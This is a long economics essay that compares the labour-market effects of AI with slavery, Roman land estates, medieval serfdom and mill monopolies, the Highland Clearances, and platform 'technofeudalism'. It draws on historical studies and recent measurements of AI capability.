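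An employer who hired an enslaved worker had to pay the owner, and that payment set the limit on wages for free workers in the same trade. Enslaved people received little more than food, clothing and shelter, but free wages did not have to fall that low.

Allen and colleagues found good evidence that hiring enslaved workers was no cheaper for US Army forts than employing free workers for the same jobs. The forts paid owners about 18 percent less than they paid free workers for the same job at the same fort in the same month, but they also fed and housed the enslaved workers. Among contracts that gave rations to both groups, the gap disappeared once the economists accounted for the number of rations. Enslaved labour was cheap for the owner, who kept most of its value. Frederick Douglass, who later became a leading abolitionist, earned a dollar and fifty cents a day as a caulker in the Maryland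 shipyards. His owner took the money every Saturday night, which saved the shipyard nothing, and sometimes gave him back six cents out of six dollars.

So the scarcity that kept the price of enslaved people high after 1808 also kept up the wages of free people who did the same work. Scarce machines would also keep wages up. In the chip shortage described earlier, an employer still pays 120 dollars for a year of a machine's work, so a person can ask for as much. When the shortage ends, the price of a year's work by either falls to 55 dollars. The shortage therefore makes chip owners rich and also protects the workers whom the chips could replace, until competition makes goods cheaper and removes that protection.

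Competition with machines could also push wages lower than competition with enslaved people could. An owner had to keep an enslaved worker alive, so the price of that labour could not stay below the cost of feeding a person. A machine needs electricity and repairs, whose cost is not tied to the price of food.

### Roman smallholders

The most famous ancient story of free people being displaced by enslaved labour comes from Italy in the second century BCE. In *Civil Wars*, Appian describes rich Romans who occupied public land, added their poor neighbours' farms "partly by purchase and partly by force", and worked these estates with enslaved people. He attributes their choice of workers to conscription, not wages, because the army could call up free labourers but not enslaved ones. Even in peacetime, he writes, free Italians had no work because the rich held the land and did not employ them.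 Plutarch gives a similar account in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus* and adds that the families whom the rich drove off the land neglected to bring up children.

Roman politicians tried to limit the process. An old law barred anyone from holding more than 500 jugera (about 330 acres) of public land and required estates to employ a certain number of free people. Appian reports that most landholders ignored it. In 133 BCE the tribune Tiberius Gracchus proposed restoring the limit and giving the surplus land to the poor.

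Many historians long accepted that the free peasantry of Roman Italy had declined. An influential reading of the census put Italy's free population at about 4.5 million in 225 BCE and 4 million in 28 BCE. Launaro's *Something Old, Something New* reviews recent estimates, which agree that the enslaved population was well below 2 million and that the free population grew, but disagree about the countryside. The historian Luuk de Ligt's lower figures imply that the number of free country people fell from 3.5 to 3.1 million even as the total grew, because the towns were growing.

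Launaro used archaeological surveys of farms, villages and villas, the headquarters of large estates, to test whether estates drove out the peasants. For 19 survey projects he drew a circle of one kilometre around each villa and compared the number of farms and villages before and after 50 BCE, inside and outside the circles. If estates had driven out the peasants, settlement should have thinned out around the villas. In 33 of the 38 zones the free rural population did not decline. The exceptions include the Albegna Valley, where the number of farms fell by 20 percent near villas and by 2 percent elsewhere. Each of his two periods covers 150 years, so the comparison could miss a crisis lasting one or two generations.

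Launaro's surveys are strong evidence against a mass disappearance of free country people, but much weaker evidence against a loss of ownership, because the remains of a farmhouse do not show who owned it. Launaro thinks that landowners often preferred to let their land to tenants, and a family that lost its farm and stayed on as tenants would leave much the same traces as one that still owned it. The loss of ownership is the part of Appian's story that matters most for a comparison with AI, because a smallholder has the harvest to live on, while a person without land or other property has only a wage.

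Historians also disagree about why people lost their land. Rosenstein's *Rome at War* models how much labour farming families needed at different stages of life and finds that they often had men to spare for the army. He argues that heavy losses in war helped sustain a sharp rise in the birth rate, which eventually left too many people for the land. If he is right, many Italians would have been landless even without slave estates, so the Roman case only weakly supports Wiener.

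### Landless whites in the cotton South

About a third of white people in the cotton belt owned neither land nor enslaved people. Merritt (2017), in *Poor Whites and the Labor Crisis in the Slave South*, argues that slavery meant most of the unskilled among them were needed only at planting and harvest. Many smallholders had lost their land because of the financial panic of 1837, and owners and traders then brought more than 800,000 enslaved people into the Deep South. White labourers mostly worked by the day, week or season, and often had to leave their families to find a job. If they asked for better pay or safer conditions, employers could bring in enslaved strikebreakers.

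Merritt's evidence partly fits the wage ceiling. Isaac Grimes, a poor white man, remembered working for 5 dollars a month and board in the late 1850s, or 60 dollars over a full year. Hiring an enslaved man in the Lower South cost an average of 196.50 dollars a year, and the hirer provided the food. If the two had been interchangeable, employers would have hired men like Grimes until the gap closed. His pay may not have been typical, and he may have worked in a poorer district. But a planter who already owned enough people to bring in the harvest had more labour than he needed for the rest of the year and no reason to pay anyone else. In those months, Grimes was competing with labour that cost its owner almost nothing extra to use. AI companies with idle chips are in a similar position, since they gain from selling any work that covers the cost of electricity.

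Poor whites could still get work digging ditches and mining because owners thought such work "too hazardous for Negro property". The average price of an enslaved man was about 1,650 dollars in the late 1850s, so a 2 percent yearly risk of death would have added 33 dollars a year to the cost of using him, whereas an employer lost no property when a free man died.

In 1858 white craftsmen in Jackson, Mississippi, met to demand that owners stop letting enslaved craftsmen hire themselves out. One speaker warned that slavery could survive only if the practice ended. Merritt thinks such threats helped push slaveholders towards secession.

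### High wages and few white people at the border

Data from the border between slave and free states do not fit a simple displacement of free workers by enslaved workers. *The Economic Effects of American Slavery* (Bleakley and Rhode, 2024) compared counties on either side of the border in 1860, where soil and climate were much alike. Per thousand acres, the slave side had about 6 more nonwhite people and 40 fewer white people. If each enslaved worker had replaced one free worker, the two numbers would have been similar. Wages were about 10 percent higher on the slave side, and farmland was worth less than half as much per acre.

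Bleakley and Rhode conclude that free people disliked living in a slave society, so employers there had to pay them more to come. If cheap enslaved labour had driven free workers out, wages on the slave side should have been lower. Landless white men might have to serve in the militia or fear a revolt, and Southern state governments spent their effort on keeping order rather than on schools. Among men who had moved to the border counties from far away, 69 percent of those born in the North and 58 percent of those born abroad lived on the free side, as did 59 percent of those from the more distant slave states, who knew what slavery was like.

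The evidence is weaker for day labourers, who competed most directly with enslaved people. The wage gap is clear for carpenters, but for day labourers it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The border was also far from the cotton belt. Just inside the cotton belt's northern edge, Bleakley and Rhode found a much larger nonwhite population but almost no change in the number of white people. This counts against a strong aversion among white people to plantations as such, although they note that the comparison needs better controls for land quality.

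The border data and Merritt's account can both be right, because wage records describe people who had jobs, and her labourers were often out of work. Many free people also avoided the competition by leaving the South. By 1860 nearly one in four male heads of household born there lived in the North, and their departure left fewer people looking for the same jobs.

### What emancipation did to free workers in a model of 1860

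Allen and colleagues modelled the entire US economy in 1860, then removed slavery from the model to see how it had affected free workers nationwide. Comparing neighbouring counties cannot show the nationwide effect, because people and goods moved between them.

They combined complete censuses of free and enslaved people with county figures on wages and output. The slave census did not record occupations, so they assumed that enslaved people worked in the same sector as their owners. This assumption puts 1.6 million of 1.94 million enslaved workers in agriculture. Free people tended to avoid malarial counties, and those who worked there earned more. Enslaved people were more likely to live in malarial counties, and in places that were hard to escape from because they were far from the North.

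In the model, free workers choose where to live, which sector to work in and how much to work, based on pay, health and surroundings. Slaveholders make these choices for the people they hold in order to maximise profit. They face one limit, which the economists explain as the risk that people will try to escape if conditions become bad enough. Free and enslaved workers have the same abilities and preferences, so an hour of one's work can replace an hour of the other's in any county and sector, which is the competition Wiener described. Counties trade with one another and with the rest of the world, so a change in one place alters wages and prices elsewhere. The economists choose each county's productivity, attractiveness and ease of coercion so that the model reproduces the labour and wage data of 1860, and then remove slavery from it in steps.

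| Step | Gain for enslaved people | Change for free workers | Yearly output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in 1860 | – | – | $292 |
| Enslaved people decide how much to work | 361% | +0.2% | $289 |
| They also keep everything they earn | 731% | +0.4% | $310 |
| They also choose jobs and places within the South | 889% | +0.2% | $301 |
| They can also move to the North | 1,192% | −0.7% | $318 |

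The gain for enslaved people at that step is the rise in pay that would have made them equally well off under slavery. The full gain is equivalent to a rise from 61 to 788 dollars a year, which Allen and colleagues call a lower bound because they cannot count the violence and humiliation. Slaveholders' profits disappear as soon as people keep what they earn. Total output rises by 9.1 percent. Manufacturing grows by about 27 percent and farming shrinks by 5 percent, as the share of freed people who work in agriculture falls from 83 to 39 percent.

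In the model, free workers are very slightly better off after emancipation than under slavery as long as the freed people have to stay in the South. They lose only when the freed people can move freely, because 69 percent then go north, where most free workers lived, and wages there fall. Slavery in the model therefore protected the average free worker from competition by confining enslaved people to Southern fields.

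The loss is small mainly because emancipation moves existing workers within the country instead of adding new ones, and freed people work less than their owners had forced them to. Their departure also raises wages in the Cotton Belt, so some free workers move there. In the model, only 2.4 percent of the free population has to move.

The figure of 0.7 percent is an average for all free people, so it does not show how the landless whites of the cotton belt fared. Wages in the model adjust until everyone has work, which rules out the unemployment that Merritt describes. The model also leaves out the disadvantages of living in a slave society, and including them could turn the small loss into a gain. Allen and colleagues compare the model with the 1870 census and find that it predicts the shifts between sectors well, but that Black Southerners moved north much less than it predicts. They suggest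 that family ties, laws restricting freed people and racial violence may explain this.

The reasons free workers lost little from competing with enslaved labour do not apply to AI. AI systems are not confined to one region or crop, and the same model can work for an accountant in Ohio and a translator in Lisbon on the same day. Companies can also expand the AI workforce by building more chips, rather than only moving existing workers around. A free worker in 1860 could escape the competition by crossing the Ohio River, but a worker who wants to escape competition from AI has to find a task that it does badly.

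### Comparative advantage

Many economists reply that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system is better than a clerk at both research and office work, but its advantage is greater in research. In an hour, it can do either research worth 100 dollars or office work that would take a clerk two hours. Using it for office work gives up 50 dollars of research for each hour of the clerk's time it saves. An employer therefore does better to keep the AI on research and hire a clerk at any wage below 50 dollars an hour.

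The argument is correct, but it depends on AI being scarce. As companies build more chips, the value of one more AI-hour falls towards the cost of supplying it. If that cost is 2 dollars, an employer can get an hour of the clerk's work from a machine for 1 dollar. The clerk can still find work, but only at 1 dollar an hour, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

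Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, reaches a similar result in a model where computing power can do all economically valuable work. As computing power expands, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the person's work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages need not fall. If pay stayed the same while the economy grew a hundredfold, workers could still buy as much as before, but a labour share of 60 percent would shrink to 0.6 percent.

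*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over increasingly complex tasks. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, and automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, if automation displaces workers faster than companies build the equipment that would make them productive in other jobs.

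In the model, scarcity can also hurt workers. A shortage of chips keeps up the price of the work that chips replace. But if the economy runs short of something people also need for production, such as land, the owners of that resource take more of the income and wages fall further.

The wage ceiling does not apply where customers care that a person does the work, as many concert audiences do. The assumption of full automation excludes such cases. They may be common enough to matter, but it is hard to know how much people would pay for human work once the machine version is almost free.

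### How far AI had replaced workers by late 2026

AI systems were quickly getting better at skilled computer work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. Most of these tasks involve software, and their answers are easy to check.

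OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that in October the company's agents, working without help, finished an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

Suppose a task takes a person three hours at 60 dollars an hour. An AI attempt costs 20 dollars, checking it takes the person half an hour, and if the attempt fails, the person does the whole task. If the AI succeeds 46 percent of the time, the company pays about 147 dollars per task on average instead of 180, and the person spends 2.1 hours on it instead of 3. At a 90 percent success rate, the cost falls to 68 dollars and the person's time to 0.8 hours. So a machine that often fails can save money while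 leaving most of the work to people. The company may even hire more people if cheaper research leads it to do much more research.

OpenAI's spending suggests that AI was still partly a complement to its researchers. The median researcher used AI worth 2,400 dollars a day at list prices, though the company's own cost is presumably lower. If OpenAI could already do without its researchers, it probably wouldn't pay for both.

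The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel prize in 2024, expects much less from AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports his estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.55 percent over a decade and that companies will profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term. Acemoglu argues that automation is profitable only when machines are much cheaper or better than people, and that very large gains would need something close to AGI. He also thinks current models fail at a lot of complex professional work. METR's results make that last claim harder to defend for software, but most jobs are not in software, and many involve tasks whose results are hard to check.

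Automating even a small share of tasks can greatly affect some workers. If the automated 5 percent of tasks were spread evenly, everyone with a 40-hour week would have two hours of work taken over, but if those tasks made up whole jobs, one worker in twenty would have to find another job. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found signs of such concentration. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, although there was no widespread loss of jobs.

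## How feudal lords drew income from land, labour duties and mills

A medieval lord lived on what his peasants' work and dues brought in each year. He usually could not sell the peasants themselves, whereas a Southern planter could sell enslaved people. In England the basic unit was the manor, an estate with its own court. The lord farmed part of the land, the demesne, for himself, and tenants worked the rest. Some tenants were free, while others, called villeins, were serfs. A villein family typically owed a money rent, some produce such as hens or eggs, several days' work on the demesne each week with extra days at harvest, and fees when a daughter married or a son took over the holding. A family that didn't pay also owed the lord a fine.

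Rough estimates for the early fourteenth century suggest that English landlords, including the Church, got about 37 percent of their income from tenants' rents and about 30 percent from demesne farming. Tithes, the tenth of the harvest that households owed the Church, made up 20 percent. The other 13 percent came from the profits of lordship, such as mills that tenants had to use. These profits made up 24 percent of income for the crown and the nobility but only 9 percent for the gentry.

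Compulsory work mattered less than people often assume. Campbell reports in *English Seigniorial Agriculture, 1250–1450* that by the end of the thirteenth century fewer than a third of villein households still did weekly work for their lord. Such duties may have accounted for only 8 percent of what lords' farms produced. Lords increasingly hired workers, who tried harder and needed less supervision, which fits Paget's complaint about the Hungarian labour rent. They kept harvest duties longest because every farmer wanted extra hands at the same time. Hiring was also cheap, because the population had grown so much that by the mid-1270s wages bought only half as much as they had at the start of the century.

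All landlords together received about 14 percent of England's national income around 1300, far from the near-total capture in Beren's account of farm rents. But peasants ate most of what they grew, so 14 percent could still have been a large part of what remained after that.

### The earl's mills at Chester

Grinding grain by hand took a household hours of work, and a watermill did it much faster. Many lords built a mill, obliged their tenants to use it and kept part of the grain as a toll. Writers on technofeudalism compare the fees of digital platforms to this toll.

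According to Victoria County History's *Economic infrastructure and institutions* (2005), the earl of Chester had a monopoly on grinding corn in the city by about 1200. Everyone except the abbot and a few others had to bring their grain to his Dee Mills. The millers later kept a sixteenth of the grain, and probably already did so then. In 1237 the lease of the mills cost £100, half of the earl's revenue from the whole city and over twenty times the figure for most other mills. When the earl died that year, the citizens destroyed the mills, and the king eventually paid to restore them.

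The monopoly needed constant enforcement. Richard the engineer, who leased the mills from the early 1270s until his death in 1315, seized grain that people sent out of the city for grinding and bread that they baked elsewhere. A special court punished offenders, and in 1355 its fines were the third most valuable item in the mills' accounts.

The mills' income also depended on the number of customers and the price of grain, since the owner sold the grain he collected. In 1346 the mills and the adjoining fishery brought in over £240 a year. The rent fell to about £166 after the Black Death and later recovered, but by 1444–45, when grain was cheap, the mills' annual revenue was only about £96. Some of the early income probably had little to do with the local monopoly, because merchants also paid the toll on grain they milled at Chester and shipped as flour to Ireland and Wales.

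Part of the toll covered the cost of grinding. In the 1580s a former miller, John Hankey, set up a rival mill driven by horses and charged the old rate of a sixteenth, while citizens were accusing the Dee millers of extortion. A sixteenth was presumably enough to cover the cost of keeping horses. The rent was whatever the Dee millers charged above a sixteenth, plus whatever they saved by using the river. In 1585 a court upheld the monopoly but ordered the leaseholder to charge only the customary toll and either accept rent for Hankey's mill or buy it.

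The milling monopoly ended when customers stopped obeying it. In the 1630s a group of maltsters openly bought ready-ground malt from outside the city and said they would go to prison rather than submit. By the 1650s the monopoly had collapsed, and in 1654 the leaseholders paid £179 in rent while their profits were allegedly only £44. The monopoly had lasted more than four centuries, far longer than any technical advantage of the mills could explain.

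### The hand-mills of St Albans

A hand-mill is a pair of small stones turned at home. It is slow, but a household that owned one could refuse to use the lord's mill if the toll was worth more than the work saved. Hand-mills therefore limited what a lord could charge, much as a free AI model limits what the owner of a slightly better one can charge. Lords could remove this limit by confiscating the hand-mills. Mills Archive's *Medieval mills and milling* mentions that St Albans Abbey took four at a single court sitting in the thirteenth century. Some tenants elsewhere chose to pay a fine and keep using their own.

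*The city of St Albans* (Victoria County History, 1908) describes how the abbot of St Albans, north of London, fought with the townspeople over milling for more than a century. The abbot was lord of the town, and in 1274 the townspeople resisted his demand that they use his mills. They appealed to the visiting Queen Eleanor, but the king's justices decided against them the next year. In 1313–14 they insisted on keeping hand-mills in their houses and lost again. In 1327, after besieging the abbey, they won recognition as free burgesses, but the agreement left the question of milling open. Four years later a new abbot took them to court, after stocking up on wine and food for the justices and magnates who would hear the case. The townspeople had to give up their charter, their seal and their common money chest, and they agreed to pay £48 a year for permission to grind their own barley.

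That payment was almost pure rent. The townspeople supplied the barley, the stones and the labour, and the abbot supplied nothing except his consent.

The abbot also paved his parlour with confiscated hand-mills, according to the local history page *St Albans Peasants Revolt*. During the rising of 1381, the townspeople forced their way in and tore up the stones. *The Peasant Revolt*, on Chest of Books, describes them breaking the stones into pieces "like blessed bread in church" so that each of them had a piece to keep. They also obtained a charter that allowed hand-mills, but it was short-lived.

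Most lords were probably less determined to stop home milling. UK Flour Millers cites a rough estimate that households ground about 20 percent of all grain themselves, and reports that lords often tolerated this as long as it didn't reduce their own mills' profits.

### Domar's explanation of serfdom

Rents and tolls brought in money only if there were peasants to pay them. In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) tried to explain when landowners would use force to keep peasants from leaving. He argued that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can.

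Suppose good land is free for anyone to take, and a family can grow 100 bushels of grain a year on it. A landowner who wants the family to work for him must let it have all 100 bushels, or it will leave and farm for itself, so he gets nothing. The country will consist mostly of family farms, as the American North did in colonial times and in the nineteenth century.

Domar points out that even if the government gives landowners all the land, they earn no income from it while land is plentiful. A landowner with empty fields gains by offering his neighbour's tenants better terms, and this competition pushes the family's share back towards 100 bushels. The competition stops only when the government also forbids peasants to move. If the family needs 50 bushels to live, its lord can then take almost 50. This income comes from his hold over the family, since land is too plentiful to earn rent.

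Landowners have little reason to keep serfs when workers are plentiful. Suppose the population grows until an estate produces 80 bushels per family and one more family would add only 55. Landless families will work for 55, so the owner keeps 25 bushels for each family he hires. If he made them serfs and left them 50 bushels, he would keep 30, but he would also have to guard them and would probably get worse work. The extra 5 bushels are hardly worth the trouble, so such people, as Domar puts it, "become free provided they stay poor".

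His main evidence came from Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state was fighting long wars and paid its soldiers with estates, which were worthless without labour. From 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the old central regions in large numbers. The richest magnates could attract peasants with privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement, while lesser landholders, who could not compete, pressed the government to forbid it. Serfdom long outlasted its original cause, and Russia did not free its serfs until 1861.

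Domar acknowledged the main weakness of his hypothesis, that it doesn't predict what governments will do. Plentiful land gives landowners a motive to bind peasants, but they also need a state that is willing and able to help. Without one, plentiful land produces free farmers. Conning later turned the hypothesis into a formal model, and his *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* adds the available technology and the initial ownership of land as further conditions.

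### Western and eastern Europe after the Black Death

The plague of 1348–49 should have been an ideal test of Domar's theory. By Campbell's estimate, it killed 1.25 million or more people in England, which suddenly made land plentiful. If Domar was right, lords should have tightened serfdom.

Lords tried to hold wages down. Prices fell by 45 percent and cash wages rose by 24 percent, so for a short time wages bought more than twice as much as before. The government limited wages from 1349, and bad harvests pushed prices back up in the 1350s, but serfdom in England kept declining. The historian Munro describes how landless labourers took over empty holdings at much lower rents, often with few or no labour duties. By the middle of the fifteenth century, most landlords had given up farming and lived on rents.

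Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value here. He suggested that the lords could not agree to restrict peasants' movement, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted to attract other lords' peasants. He also considered whether lords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but dropped the idea because English wool exports fell by 27 percent between 1350 and 1400.

In eastern Europe, forced labour increased as the population fell, a development historians call the "second serfdom". In a well-known 1976 critique, the American historian Robert Brenner argued that population decline could not explain either this outcome or the freedom peasants gained in the west, since the population had fallen in both regions. He looked instead to the relative power of lords and peasant communities.

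Later statistical tests give Domar some support. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* describes a study by the economic historians Alexander Klein and Sheilagh Ogilvie of more than 11,000 villages in Bohemia in 1757. Studying a single serf society let them hold much of the politics constant, and on balance they found heavier labour duties where there was more land per person. In nineteenth-century Britain, where employers could prosecute workers who broke contracts, Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found evidence that rising demand for labour led to more coercion. But research on European colonies points the other way, because colonisers were more likely to set up forced-labour systems in densely populated places, where labour was abundant.

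### When scarcity leads to coercion

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model that allows for both outcomes. An employer can spend money on "guns", meaning guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favour him and anything else that lets him harm a worker who refuses his offer. A worker who refuses gets what she could earn elsewhere (her outside option), minus the harm he can do her. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes a good harvest more likely.

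The employer rewards good harvests to encourage effort. Using guns to coerce the worker lets him offer a smaller reward, because she has less to gain by leaving. He saves more this way when good harvests are frequent, since he pays the reward more often. Effort makes good harvests more frequent, so the more effort he wants from a worker, the more he gains from coercing her. A more productive employer wants more effort and therefore coerces more, which leaves the worker worse off. Economists usually expect the opposite when workers are free.

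Scarce labour has two effects in this model. It makes the harvest more valuable, because fewer people produce it, and this encourages coercion, as Domar thought. It also improves workers' chances elsewhere, which discourages coercion. The net effect depends on the gap between the value of a successful harvest and the worker's outside option:

gap = P × x − u

P is the price of the crop, x is the size of a good harvest and u is what the worker could get in a job without coercion. Suppose that before a plague the harvest is worth Px = 100 and u is 40, so the gap between them is 60. If the harvest's value then rises to 105 and growing towns raise u to 80, the gap shrinks to 25 and employers coerce less. If instead foreign buyers push the harvest's value up to 130 and there are few towns, so u rises only to 45, the gap widens to 85 and employers coerce more.

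Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is roughly what happened. Eastern landowners sold grain to western Europe, where demand was high, and eastern towns were few and weak, so peasants there had fewer places to go. The fall in English prices after 1348 fits their account of the west even better than their own model does, because the value of the harvest dropped just as workers' alternatives improved. But this is an interpretation, not a test, because without measurements of both prices and alternatives, the model could explain almost any outcome. It also leaves Brenner's question about power partly open, since it treats the cost of coercion as given, when that cost depends on whether the state helps the employer.

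If AI does some of the work in an economy, the gap between what some people's work is worth and what they could earn elsewhere could widen. Suppose AI takes over most office jobs but makes the technicians who maintain data centres far more productive. Their work becomes more valuable while their other job options disappear, which gives their employers a reason to restrict them, for example with contracts that forbid working for a rival. Competition between employers would protect the technicians, as it protected Russian peasants until the law ended that competition.

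Full automation removes the lord's motive to force people to work. If a machine can bring in the harvest for 20 and feeding a worker for a year costs 50, a lord loses 30 by keeping a serf instead of using the machine. In the model, an employer uses a worker only if her work can be worth more than what she gives up by doing it. Otherwise, he has no reason to hire or coerce her.

Serfdom is the wrong comparison for a fully automated economy because lords depended on peasants for their income. They tied peasants to the land to avoid losing that income. Mill tolls also required peasants who had something to take, since the earl of Chester could collect a sixteenth of people's grain only if they had grain. People with no land and no paid work have nothing for an owner to take a share of, unless they have another source of income, such as company shares or the state.

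### Sheep in place of tenants

A better comparison for full automation is the removal of people from land that owners could use more profitably without them. In England, enclosure turned open fields and common pasture into private farms, and many villagers lost the right to graze animals. In the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landlords evicted tenants to make room for sheep.

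An example shows why an owner would replace tenants with sheep. Suppose thirty families live in a valley, and each grows food worth £10 a year and pays £3 in rent. The valley produces £300, of which the owner gets £90. If he brings in sheep, the wool and meat sell for £200, and he pays £20 for two shepherds and £40 for other expenses, which leaves him £140. He is £50 better off, although the valley produces a third less and at least twenty-eight families have to leave.

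The best-known case is the Sutherland estate in the far north of Scotland. According to Karl Marx in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), the estate drove out about 15,000 people, or 3,000 families, between 1814 and 1820. The Countess of Sutherland took over 794,000 acres and divided them into 29 large sheep farms, each with a single family living on it. By his figures, that was about one family for every hundred that had lived there before. The former tenants got about 6,000 acres on the coast, roughly two acres per family, and had to pay rent for them. Marx put the number of sheep that replaced them at 131,000. He was a fierce critic of landlords, and historians dispute how many people the estate moved.

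Highland landlords had behaved differently when they needed workers. Around 1800 many of them sold kelp, the ash of burnt seaweed, to soap and glass makers. Producing it took a great deal of labour. When tenants began leaving for North America, landlords lobbied for the Passenger Vessels Act of 1803, which made the voyage much more expensive. After the kelp price collapsed in the 1820s, some landlords paid their tenants' passage abroad. As Domar's reasoning would predict, landlords wanted to keep tenants only while their labour was profitable.

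The tenants lost their land because the law recognised the landlord's title and not their families' long occupation. Many people today are better placed because they own a house or have a pension fund. The owner of an AI company also does not need to evict anyone, since he can stop hiring instead. Conflict over land would arise only if machines needed so much space or energy that people could not afford their share. But evicted Highlanders could still find work in a Glasgow factory or on a farm in Canada, while full automation would leave people nowhere else to go for work.

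### Higher output without higher pay

An improvement that raises total output can also make owners richer without workers gaining anything. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* that this has been common for a thousand years. Medieval farmers got better ploughs and mills, but peasants stayed poor. According to the Japan Times, Acemoglu and Johnson's explanation is that rulers took the gains from better ploughs and spent them on cathedrals.

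The evidence that landlords took most of the gains is mixed. Population growth explains much of the peasants' poverty, as England's population rose from about 2.25 million in 1086 to 4.25 million in 1300, and the extra output had to feed almost twice as many people. Landlords certainly became richer in total, but their share of national income appears to have fallen from about 25 to 14 percent over the same period. The early figures are very rough. The abbot of St Albans is a better example of what Acemoglu and Johnson describe, because he stopped people from using a cheaper alternative.

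The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, fits their argument much better. It separates cotton fibre from the seeds, a job that had been so slow by hand that most of the South could not grow cotton profitably. Planters would have had to compete for free field workers by offering higher wages, but the gain from enslaved people's work went to their owners. Domar also notes that the gin made slavery much more profitable.

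Free workers could lose as well. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) call the belief that higher productivity raises wages the "productivity bandwagon" and describe how the English economist David Ricardo gave it up. In 1819 Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, in a new chapter of his main book, he accepted that a machine could raise the country's net revenue and still make part of the population "redundant". The Highland valley with its sheep is a similar case.

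Weavers probably helped to change his mind. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that English handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and less than 100 pence in 1820. One power loom could do the work of 10 to 20 handloom weavers. Workers in the new factories saw little real wage growth between 1806 and 1835. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity from about 1850, and *Power and Progress*, the Goodman Institute's short summary of their book, attributes it to trade unions and the growing political power of the working class.

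A generation before the power loom, machines had taken over spinning without such a collapse. Many home spinners became weavers, because cheap yarn had created a great deal of weaving work. When machines took over weaving, the weavers had no comparable job to move to. Clerks who lose routine work to AI may likewise move to checking its output or dealing with difficult customers. If AI can soon do those jobs too, the clerks will have no comparable work to move to, like the weavers of 1820.

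## Whether AI and platform companies collect feudal rents

The townspeople of St Albans once paid their abbot £48 a year for permission to grind their own barley. Supporters of the technofeudalism thesis argue that large technology companies now depend mainly on similar payments, which businesses and workers make to reach customers. They first applied the thesis to marketplaces, app stores and ride-hailing apps, and later to AI.

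### Varoufakis on cloud rent

In his book *Technofeudalism*, the Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis popularised the idea that platform companies collect feudal rents. He calls the networks of algorithms, data centres and fibre-optic cables that platforms run on "cloud capital". *Big Tech are the new Soviets* (Varoufakis, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who searches Amazon for an espresso machine. Amazon's algorithm uses years of data on the shopper's purchases to steer them to the most expensive machine they are willing to pay for. Amazon then keeps up to 40 percent of the price, a share Varoufakis calls cloud rent. The manufacturer accepts this because its machines would otherwise never appear near the top of the results.

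Varoufakis writes that old industrial monopolists such as Ford and Edison used their capital to make cars and electricity, while Amazon's cloud capital "produces nothing". *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, his answer to Marxist critics on ZNetwork, also defines cloud capital as machines that make no commodities but let their owners extract rent.

Only part of a 40 percent fee is rent. If Amazon keeps 80 dollars from the sale of a 200-dollar espresso machine and spends 50 on storage, delivery and running the website, the rent is 30. Varoufakis offers no such breakdown. The size of the fee is also uncertain, since the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, in *Capitalists Hate Capitalism* (2024), puts it at half of every dollar that merchants bring in, citing Varoufakis's book.

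Varoufakis also says that users work for the platforms without pay, because every click and review improves the algorithm. In his book he calls these users "cloud serfs". This part of the comparison is weak because a serf gave up days he could have spent on his own fields, while a shopper produces data just by shopping.

User data may also explain less of the companies' income than Varoufakis suggests. In *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), the technology critic Evgeny Morozov compares Google with the music service Spotify. Both collect user data and sell advertising, but in 2020 Spotify lost $810 million while Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned $41 billion. Morozov attributes the difference to what they pay for content. Spotify paid record labels $10 billion for music between 2006 and 2018, while Google pays publishers no comparable fee for the pages its search engine lists.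 If he is right, much of Google's income comes from getting an input for free rather than from charging for access. AI companies have also trained their models largely on text that other people wrote.

### Durand, Dean and Kotkin

The French economist Cédric Durand published *Techno-féodalisme* in 2020. American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, a critical review essay, calls it the only book on the subject worth engaging with. Durand describes four sources of rent:

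- patents, copyrights and trademarks
- control of a whole supply chain, as Walmart or Apple has
- exclusive data sets that a company gathers as it operates
- software and designs, whose owner can serve more customers at almost no extra cost while suppliers of physical parts must pay for every additional unit

He mainly argues that people become dependent on platforms. Their data and contacts are most useful on the platform that holds them, so moving to a rival is hard and competition weakens. Companies then have more to gain from extending their control than from producing more cheaply.

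The American political theorist Jodi Dean prefers the word "neofeudalism", and uses Uber as her example in New Left Review's *Same as it ever was*. Uber collects a fee on every ride because drivers and passengers can't find each other without it. Many drivers borrow to buy a car and must then keep driving to repay the loan, which ties them to the platform. Dean also argues that private rules, such as compulsory arbitration and contracts that forbid working for a rival, are displacing public law.

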